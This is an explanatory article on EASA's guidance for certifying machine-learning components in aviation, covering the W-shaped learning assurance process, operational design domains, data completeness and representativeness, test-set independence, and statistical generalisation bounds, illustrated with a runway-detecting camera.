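# EASA's data, generalisation and robustness requirements for machine learning

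## What EASA asks for and what legal force it has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment, and it drafts the safety rules that the European Commission adopts. For several years it has been working out what a company should show before a machine-learning component may take on a safety-related task in a cockpit, control tower or maintenance hangar. In machine learning, developers fit a model to data instead of writing explicit instructions for its behaviour. The most detailed finished text on the subject is Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dated March 2024. The paper lists what EASA expects to ask of an applicant (the company seeking approval), but it is not law. Its technical core covers the data, the model's performance on new inputs, and its behaviour in adverse conditions.

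### Why tracing breaks down

Regulators want the odds of a failure that could destroy an airliner to be about one in a billion per flight hour, and nobody can test software long enough to show that. Aviation authorities therefore judge how engineers built the software, an approach called development assurance. The main standard for airborne software is ED-12C, known in the United States as DO-178C. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements into system requirements, then software requirements, then code. They must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. They also measure which parts of the code the tests ran, because code that never ran means either that a test is missing or that the code does something nobody asked for.

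A camera in the nose of an aircraft can feed images to software that finds the runway and reports where its corners are, so that other equipment can work out whether the aircraft is on the right path to land. A programmer could try to write this software by hand, using rules about straight edges that converge, and could trace each rule to a requirement. A neural network does the job better, but its code is a short, generic routine of multiplications and additions. It detects runways rather than other objects because of its weights, a few million numbers set by training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Processing one photograph runs practically every line of the code, so full test coverage provides almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next photograph.

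A higher-level requirement such as "find the runway" also does not break down into smaller ones, because nobody can write out what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) made the same point more generally, saying that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

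The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use and wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on board (quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*). EASA keeps the safety target unchanged but accepts a different kind of evidence for the learned part, which it calls learning assurance. This is a planned set of activities meant to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process well enough for the component to perform as specified, generalise and withstand disturbance. In Issue 2, EASA concedes that applicants may not always manage to open the black box, and it provides separate guidance for the remaining risk.

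### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development assurance as a V, with requirements running down the left arm to the code and tests running back up the right. EASA adds a second V inside the first for data and training, making a W. A dotted line separates the ordinary aviation engineering at the top from everything specific to machine learning below.

The applicant begins the requirements by describing how people will use the system and under what conditions, then refines those conditions into the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges of operating conditions for which the machine-learning component is designed. For the runway camera, the system-level conditions might be daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. The ODD adds parameters that matter only to the component; for a camera, EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range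 of one parameter may depend on another, so the applicant could allow a long detection distance in clear air and a shorter one in haze. The ODD is often narrower than the system-level conditions, but exceptionally it may be wider in one respect if that improves the model. Experts in the aircraft system and in the component then review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

The next stage is data management. The applicant collects runway images that fit the ODD, labels the corners, cleans the data, and divides it into three sets: one to fit the model, one to choose between candidate models and one to test the final model. In learning management, the applicant then fixes the type of model, the training method, the measures of success and any promise about performance on unseen images. Training begins only after these decisions. The developers then verify the trained model on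 the test images, which they have kept out of training, and check how stable the model is.

A model is usually trained on a large office computer, so in the implementation step engineers convert it to fit the aircraft's hardware, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. The converted version is called the inference model. Conversion can shift the corners that the model outputs by a pixel or two, or occasionally by much more, so the applicant verifies the inference model again with the test data. The inner part of the W ends with an independent verification of data and learning, which uses the finished model to confirm that the data sets and training met their requirements. The component then returns to ordinary integration and testing with the rest of the aircraft.

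An applicant is expected to go through this process more than once. If the camera performs badly at dusk, the team can collect more dusk images, change the model, or exclude dusk from the ODD and accept a more limited product. Any new requirements go back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because a restriction that suits the model may create a hazard elsewhere, for example if a pilot does not know that the camera is unreliable at dusk.

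The ODD does much of what tracing used to do. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the next issue of the concept paper, EASA now describes the domain as a "proxy" for traceability, because the applicant cannot say which rule produced an output but can say that the output arose inside declared boundaries. This adds discipline, but it is also a weak point because the data, the tests and the promised performance all take their scope from the same description. If nobody lists snow on the runway as a condition, the images will probably lack it and the tests will not reveal the gap. The main safeguard at that stage is the expert review.

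Issue 2 also covers only models that are "frozen" at approval, meaning they have stopped learning. EASA confirmed to Halldale, in comments on the later rule proposal, that certified systems may not learn during operation. This is because test results describe one set of weights, and a camera system that adjusted itself after every landing would soon be running a different model from the one the applicant tested. Developers can still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled, documented change. Britain's Military Aviation Authority similarly warned in its notice *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) that adaptive systems in safety-related roles would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

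### Objectives, means of compliance and levels

EASA writes its expectations as numbered objectives. Each objective states what the applicant should achieve, and a means of compliance is a way of achieving it that EASA accepts. Under Objective DA-03, for example, the applicant should define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the conditions set for the whole system. The objective doesn't specify how to choose the parameters, and the accompanying "anticipated" means of compliance is mostly that they should come from industry standards. Where an objective has no settled means of compliance, the applicant has to invent a method and persuade EASA that it is good enough. In Issue 2, EASA admits that current technology may fall short of some of its objectives.

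Two separate scales decide how much of this applies. The first is the AI level, which describes how authority is shared between person and machine:

- **Level 1** is assistance. At 1A the runway camera draws an outline on the pilot's display, and at 1B it also suggests breaking off the approach. The pilot takes every decision and carries it out.
- **Level 2** is teaming. The system can select and carry out actions, such as steering towards the runway, while the pilot oversees it and can override it. At 2A it follows a fixed division of tasks, and at 2B the division can change during flight.
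- **Level 3** is advanced automation. A person monitors from a distance (3A) or takes no part at all (3B), as with a cargo drone that lands itself.

EASA's roadmap also has a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background with no link to a decision. The pilots' association objects to the higher levels. It told Halldale that it cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

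The second scale is the assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure would be. The same camera could have a low level if it repeats what a certified landing aid already shows, and a high one if the crew has no other guidance in cloud. For conventional software, a lower level means fewer objectives and less independent checking. EASA applies the same principle to machine learning in Issue 2, where a chapter on proportionality adjusts the objectives to both scales. For example, test data must be strictly independent at high levels, but EASA could tolerate some overlap with the training data for a low-criticality use.

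At the top of the scale EASA does not yet accept machine learning at all.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives for conventional software (ED-12C) | Machine learning EASA will initially accept (Issue 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | None |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | None |
| C | Major | 62 | Supervised learning |
| D | Minor | 26 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

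Supervised learning uses labelled examples, such as images with the runway corners marked, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA says it set the ceiling because operating experience is limited and several hard objectives lack means of compliance at the highest levels. It set equivalent limits for air traffic systems. Issue 2 also forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component. The next issue may soften this approach. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a possible reduction of one level for systems shown to make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

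### The documents in order

The technical ideas come from two joint studies that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based pilot aids, published in 2020 and 2021. The first used a visual landing system much like the runway camera and introduced the W-shaped process. EASA published Issue 1 of the concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in December 2021. It covered only systems that assist people. Issue 2 added Level 2 and a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning.

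Between 2022 and 2024, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet the hardest objectives. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded it. EASA writes that its three tasks covered the completeness and representativeness of data, the generalisation of models, and the robustness of algorithms and models. EASA used the project's interim results in Issue 2.

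EASA's formal rulemaking produced its first proposal on 10 November 2025, when the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The NPA proposes detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material on AI trustworthiness, according to the full title listed in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It builds on Issue 2 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Approvals are expected much later than the guidance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training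 at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

### What binds an applicant today

None of these documents binds applicants in general. The concept papers are guidance by their own description, and the NPA is a draft. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on the NPA had closed in March, EASA's responses were pending, and a second proposal, for individual aviation domains, was still to come. That second step is the larger one, as the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. Until that step is complete, even finished specifications would be a general framework with little connection to the rules a particular applicant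 has to meet.

A company that wants to certify the runway camera now has to satisfy the existing aviation rules, which have no provisions specific to machine learning. In practice it will still encounter the concept paper, because EASA notes in Issue 2 that it may apply the material to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle questions between the agency and an applicant that the standard rules don't cover. The objectives then carry real weight for that applicant, whatever their status for others.

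The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, affects certified aircraft equipment only indirectly. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk obligations, to December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council gave final approval to a package of changes to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new dates matter less for the runway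 camera than EASA's own timetable, because the Act's requirements can apply to it only through an aviation rule.

Industry is supposed to supply much of the missing detail. WG-114/G-34, a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, has been writing a process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EASA described the work as unfinished in March 2024, and *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's November 2025 slides for the agency, still lists the group among the efforts contributing to EASA's guidance. After publication, EASA would also have to recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, as it has done for ED-12C. Until then, applicants have to defend their own methods objective by objective.

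## Evidence about the data

Before the developers of the runway camera collect any images, they have to write down what the images should show and how good they should be. EASA's Issue 2 has two objectives for this. Under DA-03, while refining the parameters of the ODD, the applicant should identify ordinary data, the extreme cases that matter and the combinations of extremes that cannot occur, such as fresh snow at 35 °C. Under DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements (DQRs). These cover the data's accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling and integrity, and whether they are recent enough for the period of intended use. They also set how complete and representative the data should be, and how independent the training, validation and test sets should be of one another.

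EASA built the list on ED-76A, an existing standard for aeronautical data such as navigation databases. Accuracy and origin apply easily to machine learning data, because an inspector can check them one record at a time. Completeness, representativeness and independence cause most of the difficulty, because they are properties of a whole data set and its relation to the conditions of flight.

### From collection to verification

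Under DM-01, the applicant identifies its data sources and collects data that fit the ODD, and under DM-02 it checks the labels against the DQRs. A contractor may do the labelling if the applicant sets the required quality. In unsupervised learning, only the test set needs labels.

Objectives DM-03 to DM-05 cover data preparation. The applicant defines and documents how it cleans the data and turns them into inputs for the model, for instance by computing speed from positions and times. Routine steps can damage the data. A missing radar position in a recorded flight is commonly replaced with an average value, which may be a point the aircraft never passed through. If the camera team discards outliers, it may throw away its few images taken into low sun. EASA therefore wants a mechanism to ensure that the data still meet the DQRs after every transformation.

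Under DM-06 the applicant divides the data into the three sets, and DM-07 calls for verification throughout data management. The applicant should be able to trace each data set back to its source and reproduce every operation performed on it. The applicant should also look for errors and bias. EASA's examples include using different cameras in development and operation, taking data from a single source, and mistakes by annotators. Labelling mistakes in the test set are a particular problem. If the annotators habitually place a runway corner two pixels too far left, a model that has learned the same offset will score better than one that finds the true corner. Issue 2 covers deliberate corruption of the data, known as poisoning, separately.

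NPA 2025-07 responds to rules including the EU AI Act, whose Article 10 requires training, validation and testing sets to meet quality criteria. The Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation. The regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, told Halldale that the NPA sets "high-level, technology-independent requirements", which suggests that it does not name specific statistical tests. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 extends correctness, completeness and representativeness beyond data sets to training scenarios and the knowledge bases of symbolic AI. A reinforcement learning system produces its own experience by acting, usually in a simulator, so the applicant has to justify the scenarios used there.

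### Completeness

Data are complete when they cover the whole ODD and the requirements. One method in EASA's guidance is to divide the ODD into cells. The applicant treats each parameter as an axis, divides it into intervals as fine as that parameter needs, and counts the samples in each resulting cell. An empty cell is a combination of conditions for which the model has no example.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the camera team divides each of six parameters (distance, height, sideways offset, sun angle, visibility and brightness) into ten intervals, it gets 10⁶, or a million, cells. Adding four more parameters, such as runway width, surface wetness, camera vibration and the aircraft's heading relative to the runway, brings the total to 10¹⁰, or ten billion. At one image per second, each in a new cell, the team would need about 317 years to fill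 them all, and one image per cell would still be very weak evidence.

The team can reduce the number of cells by leaving out combinations that dependencies between parameters make impossible, and by using coarser intervals. It could also cover only every pair of conditions. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of intervals, so only 4,500 combinations need examples, and a single image covers 45 of them. But the team may then miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions are combined, such as glare that appears only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft approaches from one direction. Somebody who knows runways and cameras therefore has to decide which larger combinations to check. The usefulness of a cell count also depends on how well experts chose the parameters and intervals.

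EASA also lists methods from MLEAP's interim results. Principal component analysis reduces data with many dimensions to two or three for plotting. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and treats clusters and holes as possible signs of incompleteness. A hole may also be a combination that never occurs, and a plot of two dimensions can hide gaps in the several hundred others. For data with few features, a graph-based analysis follows combinations of features as branches of a tree and shows how much of the data each pattern accounts for. If a few patterns account for three quarters of the records, the rest of the ODD may be thinly covered.

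### Representativeness

Representative data have the same distribution as the inputs in operation. For simple parameters the applicant can use standard goodness-of-fit tests, which measure whether a sample differs from an expected distribution by more than chance would explain. Say the camera team expects 60% of approaches in sunshine, 30% under cloud and 10% at dusk. It takes one image from each of 1,000 separate approaches and finds 640, 310 and 50. The chi-square test squares each difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

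40²/600 + 10²/300 + 50²/100 ≈ 28

With three categories, a total above about 6 is suspicious, and a total of 28 or more would occur by chance less than once in a million samples. The team has too few dusk images. For a continuous parameter such as altitude, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test makes a similar check by measuring the largest gap between two cumulative curves.

These tests need a reliable description of operating conditions to compare the data against, and EASA calls the lack of one a major difficulty. They also usually examine one parameter at a time, so a dataset with the right share of dusk images could pass even if all of those images came from the same airport.

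Representativeness can also conflict with completeness. If one approach in a thousand faces directly into a low sun, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten such cases, too few to train on or to test with confidence. In slides for a stakeholder day on the MLEAP project, EASA (2024) called the balance between representativeness and diversity "a delicate task". The usual remedy is to collect extra examples of the rare condition and give each one less weight when estimating average performance. To set that weight, the applicant has to know how rare the condition is.

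For images, EASA warns that tests on simple parameters may be too shallow. Two collections can match in brightness, time of day and distance even if one shows farmland behind every runway and the other shows car parks and harbours. EASA accepts that nobody can codify all possible backgrounds. One of its suggestions, from the 2020 study with Daedalean, is that the applicant build a discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it belongs to the intended distribution. This probability must be high for data sets that belong and low for others. These checks don't require labelled images, so the applicant can use large amounts of raw footage.

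The strength of the evidence a discriminator provides depends on the unsuitable data sets used to check it. Almost any function could reject street scenes. The team needs a discriminator that would reject a set of runway images with no worn paint or sand drifting over the markings, and they can check this only if someone thinks of those conditions.

Representativeness is easier to test when the inputs are recorded numbers. For example, an air traffic management use case in Annex 2 of Issue 2 predicts aircraft trajectories in three dimensions plus time, with a model for climb and descent rates. EASA presents its use cases as partial applications of the guidance. An applicant can compare altitudes or temperatures directly with traffic and weather records, which isn't possible with the background of a photograph. The applicant still has to watch for rare aircraft types and for many near-identical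 records from the same flight.

### Independence

In the means of compliance for DM-07, EASA explains independence of the test set as having "no common data point" with the training and validation sets. Under its broader guidance on representativeness, data should be "independently sampled from the input space". A team can meet the narrow wording and still fall far short of the broader aim.

Suppose the camera team films 100 landing approaches, keeps 1,000 frames from each, and randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and validation and 20% to testing. No frame is in both sets, so the split meets the narrow wording. Yet about 96% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training and validation set, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, with the same runway, sunlight and aircraft. A network that had largely memorised these approaches would do very well on the test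 and could still fail on a new one.

The team also has much less evidence than 100,000 frames suggest. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two frames from the same approach. With ρ = 0.5, the result is 100,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5), or about 200. Doubling the frame rate would double the number of files and leave the effective size at about 200. Filming another 100 approaches would raise it to about 400. The same problem upsets the goodness-of-fit tests, which assume independent samples and would treat 1,000 frames of one cloudy afternoon as 1,000 separate observations of cloud.

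It is better to split by flight, so that all frames from one approach go into the same set. If the camera will have to work at runways it has never seen, the team should also split by runway, because two flights to the same airport share buildings, markings and surroundings. This makes the test less biased but effectively smaller. Twenty approaches held back for testing contain 20,000 frames, but at the same correlation they are equivalent to only about 40 independent frames. EASA also notes that if poor test results lead the team to correct the data or the training settings, the test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new one.

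At low criticality, EASA could accept some overlap between the sets, and it gives an acceptable ratio of common data as an example. This ratio is a poor measure of how much independence the sets lose, because it is zero in the random split above. A limit on how many flights or runways the sets share would be more informative.

### Synthetic data

When real images are scarce, an applicant can augment existing ones by rotating, flipping or cropping them, or generate synthetic data with models, digital twins or simulated sensors. EASA accepts both as ways to repair gaps in completeness or representativeness. If the team flips its images before dividing them into training and test sets, an original may land in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. A search for duplicates may miss the pair because the files differ.

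EASA is stricter about testing. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, where collecting real data could be dangerous. A simulated image of a runway in low sun depends on what the simulator's programmers know about glare. If they left out reflections from the windscreen, a vision model that passes in simulation may fail in the aircraft.

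The exception is a surrogate model, which developers train to imitate a slower or larger high-fidelity model. EASA allows its test set to consist entirely of the high-fidelity model's output. This is sound because the surrogate's task is to reproduce that output, and the applicant can compute the right answer for any input. Even a perfect score shows only that the surrogate matches the high-fidelity model, including any errors that model makes, so the applicant needs separate evidence that the high-fidelity model matches reality.

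### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP consortium spent part of its two years testing methods for assessing data. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) breaks completeness and representativeness down into more than fifteen factors, which come from the technical requirements that shape the ODD, the development process and other DQRs. The researchers drew on more than 80 academic and industrial references, selected the methods that looked usable, and tried them first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks.

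The first of the three aviation tasks was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose data are tables of numbers. The second was detecting lightning strikes and dents in photographs of aircraft, indoors and outdoors. The third was transcribing the speech of air traffic controllers. For the transcription task, EASA's slides list about 150 hours of Airbus recordings, with French and Chinese accents, and an operating domain that includes types of noise, speech rates and the names of airport checkpoints.

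The methods gave some information about the tables and the images, but the speech experiments produced no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues call the findings encouraging overall and dismissed few methods. But most of the tools were designed for other purposes, and none could isolate even a few of the fifteen factors. If a tool gives a data set a poor score, the applicant still has to work out whether the ODD, the collection or the labelling caused it. The researchers concluded that every method remains "fuzzy" and needs rigorous expert analysis, and that no single tool is enough for any problem.

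EASA had already reached the same conclusion from the interim results. In Issue 2, it says applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. This gives applicants no fixed threshold to meet. Two competent teams could examine the same images and disagree about whether the dataset is complete, and EASA would have to judge their arguments.

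Galibert and colleagues offer a practical method that uses both the ODD and the trained model. The ODD guides data collection at the start, and once a model exists, its mistakes show where the data need work. If the runway camera does badly on short runways, the team can look for more images of them. This works only for conditions that already appear somewhere in the data, because the team can only see mistakes on images the model has been given.

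### An ODD for collision avoidance

All these methods start from a list of parameters. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) points out that EASA specifies certain properties of an ODD but gives developers no guidance on its format or how to define it. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center tried to supply a procedure and applied it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system. Such systems use precalculated tables to advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, but the tables are difficult to store on certified avionics hardware. PYCASX compresses them with neural networks, which take less memory but do not reproduce the tables perfectly.

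The procedure begins with the system's users and their tasks. The developers then describe the operating conditions of the whole system, divide the system into functions, and derive the ODD of the machine-learning component. They record the ODD in a table of each parameter's range and distribution, which also helps them choose the network's inputs.

Werner and colleagues report that their ODD is more detailed than others written for the same use case. This is useful evidence that a team can carry out the first step of EASA's process in an orderly way. It is weaker evidence that the ODD is complete, because a more detailed ODD can still lack a parameter that its predecessors lacked. Extra detail also multiplies the number of cells to fill. Collision avoidance is a favourable case, since a modest set of numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, captures most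 of the information the network needs, whereas a camera image can't be described so briefly.

### Scenes that nobody can list

That difference leads to the most serious objection to the data objectives. An applicant can show that its images cover every parameter it has listed, but it can't list everything that might appear in front of a camera. A construction crane, a newly painted taxiway or smoke from a burning field could each confuse the runway detector without being covered by any listed parameter. On this view, data for open-ended visual scenes can be complete only relative to the applicant's list.

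I think the objection is correct as far as it goes, and EASA's own remarks about backgrounds come close to conceding it.

The replies to it mostly change what the applicant has to show. The simplest is to narrow the ODD. A camera approved for twelve named runways needs data about those runways and their surroundings. A team can survey and photograph them through the seasons, although cranes and smoke can still appear there.

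Another reply is to detect unfamiliar inputs in service. EASA wants applicants to capture requirements at the start for monitoring the ODD and detecting inputs unlike the training data. If the camera can detect an unfamiliar scene and withdraw its output, the gap in the data may reduce availability instead of safety. The detector then needs its own evidence that it works, and its developers face the same problem of choosing unfamiliar scenes to test it on. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts in Proposed Issue 03 that no one can exhaustively verify a learning system, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty.

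The strongest reply is that if the applicant draws its test approaches at random from real operations, cranes and smoke will appear about as often as they do in service, whether or not anyone listed them. Average performance on such a sample therefore accounts for unlisted conditions. This works well for common unlisted conditions but badly for rare ones. A condition that occurs on one approach in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 approaches, so the applicant must still rely on experts to think of it.

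## Statistical evidence that performance will carry over to new inputs

The applicant has to show that a model will do about as well on images from future flights as on the images used to develop it. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA called such guarantees "the main challenge" when it opened the first version of its guidance for comment that year. Under Issue 2, the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds (objective LM-04) and verify them on the test set (objective LM-14).

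### The gap and its two tolerances

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. If the runway camera badly misplaces a corner on 1% of the training images and will do so on 3% of images in service, the gap is 0.02. Nobody can measure the second figure before the camera enters service, so the applicant states a limit that very probably holds:

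P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the gap the applicant promises not to exceed, and δ is the chance that the promise is wrong because the data happened to be misleading. Suppose a thousand teams each drew their own images at random from the same operating conditions and made the same calculation with δ = 0.001. On average, at most one team would have a larger gap than it promised, and that team would have no way of knowing. A δ of 0.001 therefore describes how reliable the evidence is and does not mean that the camera fails once in a thousand landings.

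The choice of model affects the generalisation gap, so under LM-07 the applicant weighs bias against variance. Bias is the error that remains however many images the team collects, because the model is too simple for the task. Variance is how much the model changes when the team retrains it on a different sample. It is high when a flexible model has fitted chance details of its training images. EASA suggests estimating both by training repeatedly on different subsets of the data. It also accepts a simpler model with more bias if that model meets the performance requirements.

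Before training, the applicant sets limits on bias and variance, and under LM-08 it checks the selected model against them. EASA's suggested measures are odd because they are the mean and statistical variance of the error on the training data. A network that had memorised every training image would have no error on that data, so it would get a perfect result on both measures despite its high variance. The repeated training under LM-07 should expose such a network, and so should LM-09, under which the applicant measures performance on the test set and passes the result to the safety assessment.

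### Bounds from the complexity of the model

The oldest way to bound the gap needs no test set. It goes back to a 1971 paper by the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and EASA prints this version in Issue 2:

gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the model family is. It is the largest number of examples for which the family contains a model to fit each possible set of yes-or-no labels. If a family can fit any labels on a million images, then fitting their true labels is no evidence that a model will perform well on new images. Fitting the training labels is evidence of this when N is much larger than d.

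A network with a few million weights can easily have a VC dimension in the millions. If d is 1 million and N is 10 million, 2N/d is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. The fraction under the root is then about 0.3, so the bound limits the gap only to about 0.55. A camera system with a 1% error on its training images could be wrong on more than half of new images without violating the bound. To lower the limit to 0.01, the team would need about 124 billion images, which would take almost 4,000 years to collect at one per second.

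The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of inputs. Trained networks usually perform far better than it guarantees. In Issue 2, EASA acknowledges that for large models the bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", but it lets applicants use tighter ones if they become available.

Compression, which EASA mentions, is one source of sharper bounds. If the team can write its model down in k bits, using a code fixed before it saw the data, the model is one of at most 2ᵏ possibilities and the gap is below

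√((k · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

Three million weights of eight bits each make 24 million bits, and with 10 million images the limit is about 0.91, worse than before. If the team could compress the network to 100,000 bits without harming its performance, the limit would fall to about 0.06. A limit of 0.01 would require compressing the network to about 360 bytes.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a network drawn at random from a spread of similar ones. The bound grows with the distance between that spread and one chosen before training. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute meaningful bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Later researchers tightened the bounds partly by using some of the data to choose the starting spread and the rest to calculate the bound, which is close to holding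 back a test set. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues still judged bounds from learning theory too loose for large networks.

MLEAP's second task was to find something better for applicants. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues updated a classification of bounds from the first EASA-Daedalean study and examined Airbus and open-source models on the project's three aviation tasks. They warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A team that used such a measure to choose between two networks would tend to pick the worse one. They also list more ordinary pitfalls, such as a badly chosen training objective or a poor split of the data.

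### Bounds from a held-out test set

EASA's alternative for the time being is to calculate the bound from test data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average error on n independent test images can lie from the true average:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The complexity of the model does not appear in the formula, because the team fixed the model before anyone looked at the test images. With 100,000 independent images and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.006. If the images come from only 100 approaches and amount to about 200 independent ones, ε is about 0.14, and a camera with a measured error of 1% might have a true error of 15%. Halving ε takes four times as many images, while reducing δ a millionfold, from one in a thousand to one in a billion, takes less than three times as many.

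This kind of test is enough for many ordinary targets. The MLEAP team aimed for a 10% word error rate in transcribing air traffic controllers and 95% accuracy in finding damage on aircraft. If a damage detector found all of 59 independently chosen dents, the result would support a claim of at least 95% detection with 95% confidence.

The calculation fails if the team keeps reusing the same test set. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of the second EASA-Daedalean study, allows a team to evaluate several models on the test set but warns that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantee. A team that fixes a list of 100 candidate models beforehand can correct for their number by replacing δ with δ/100, which raises ε only from 0.006 to 0.008. There is no such simple correction when engineers study the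 failures and use them to design the next model.

A low average error can also hide a condition in which the system often fails. If dusk accounts for 1% of approaches, a camera that always fails at dusk can still have an average error of 1%. Under LM-16, EASA expects the applicant to evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters of ten intervals each give 4,500 combinations. If 100,000 independent images were spread evenly, each combination would have 1,000 of them, and a limit that held for all the combinations at once would be about 0.09. The applicant would need far more data to make the limit for each condition as tight as the limit for the average.

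Using test data for LM-04 also makes LM-14 nearly circular, because the applicant would be verifying a bound with the data that produced it. A complexity bound avoids this circularity, but it is so loose that almost any test result will confirm a promised gap of less than 0.55. LM-14 works best when the applicant commits to a small bound before testing, so that the test results could contradict it.

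According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two objectives. S-LM-06 requires a bound before testing, while SU-LM-14 requires one afterwards and also takes over the old LM-14. The "S" seems to stand for supervised learning and the "U" for unsupervised. If so, only applicants using supervised learning would have to provide the earlier bound. The split removes the circularity, but developers of large networks still lack a good way to meet S-LM-06.

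The rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is broader and covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It responds to a part of the EU AI Act that includes Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A declared accuracy is a weaker commitment than LM-04 because it need not include an error margin.

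### Checking every input

For some components, the applicant can avoid statistics altogether. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used neural networks to compress two simplified collision-avoidance tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They then ran the networks on every entry and stored the entries that came out wrong in a separate table, which the system checks first. They call the combination a Safety Net.

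The networks alone reproduced an average of 99.65% of the entries for turns and 97.77% of those for climbs and descents. With the corrections added, the error on the table entries and the gap are both exactly zero. The two systems take up about 5 and 223 mebibytes, compared with the researchers' figure of 4 gibibytes (4,096 mebibytes) for the original table.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest point, so the applicant still needs to show that the rounding is safe. The method is also hard to scale. Each part of the simplified turning system has 53,792 points, while the researchers estimate about 1.2 billion for the full standard. The method cannot be used for the runway camera, because the number of possible greyscale images of even 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits, and no table lists the right answers.

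### Failure rates too low to test

For rare failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires far more trials than necessary because it ignores how low the measured error is. A better calculation uses the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million therefore takes about 3 million failure-free trials, while Hoeffding's inequality would require more than a trillion.

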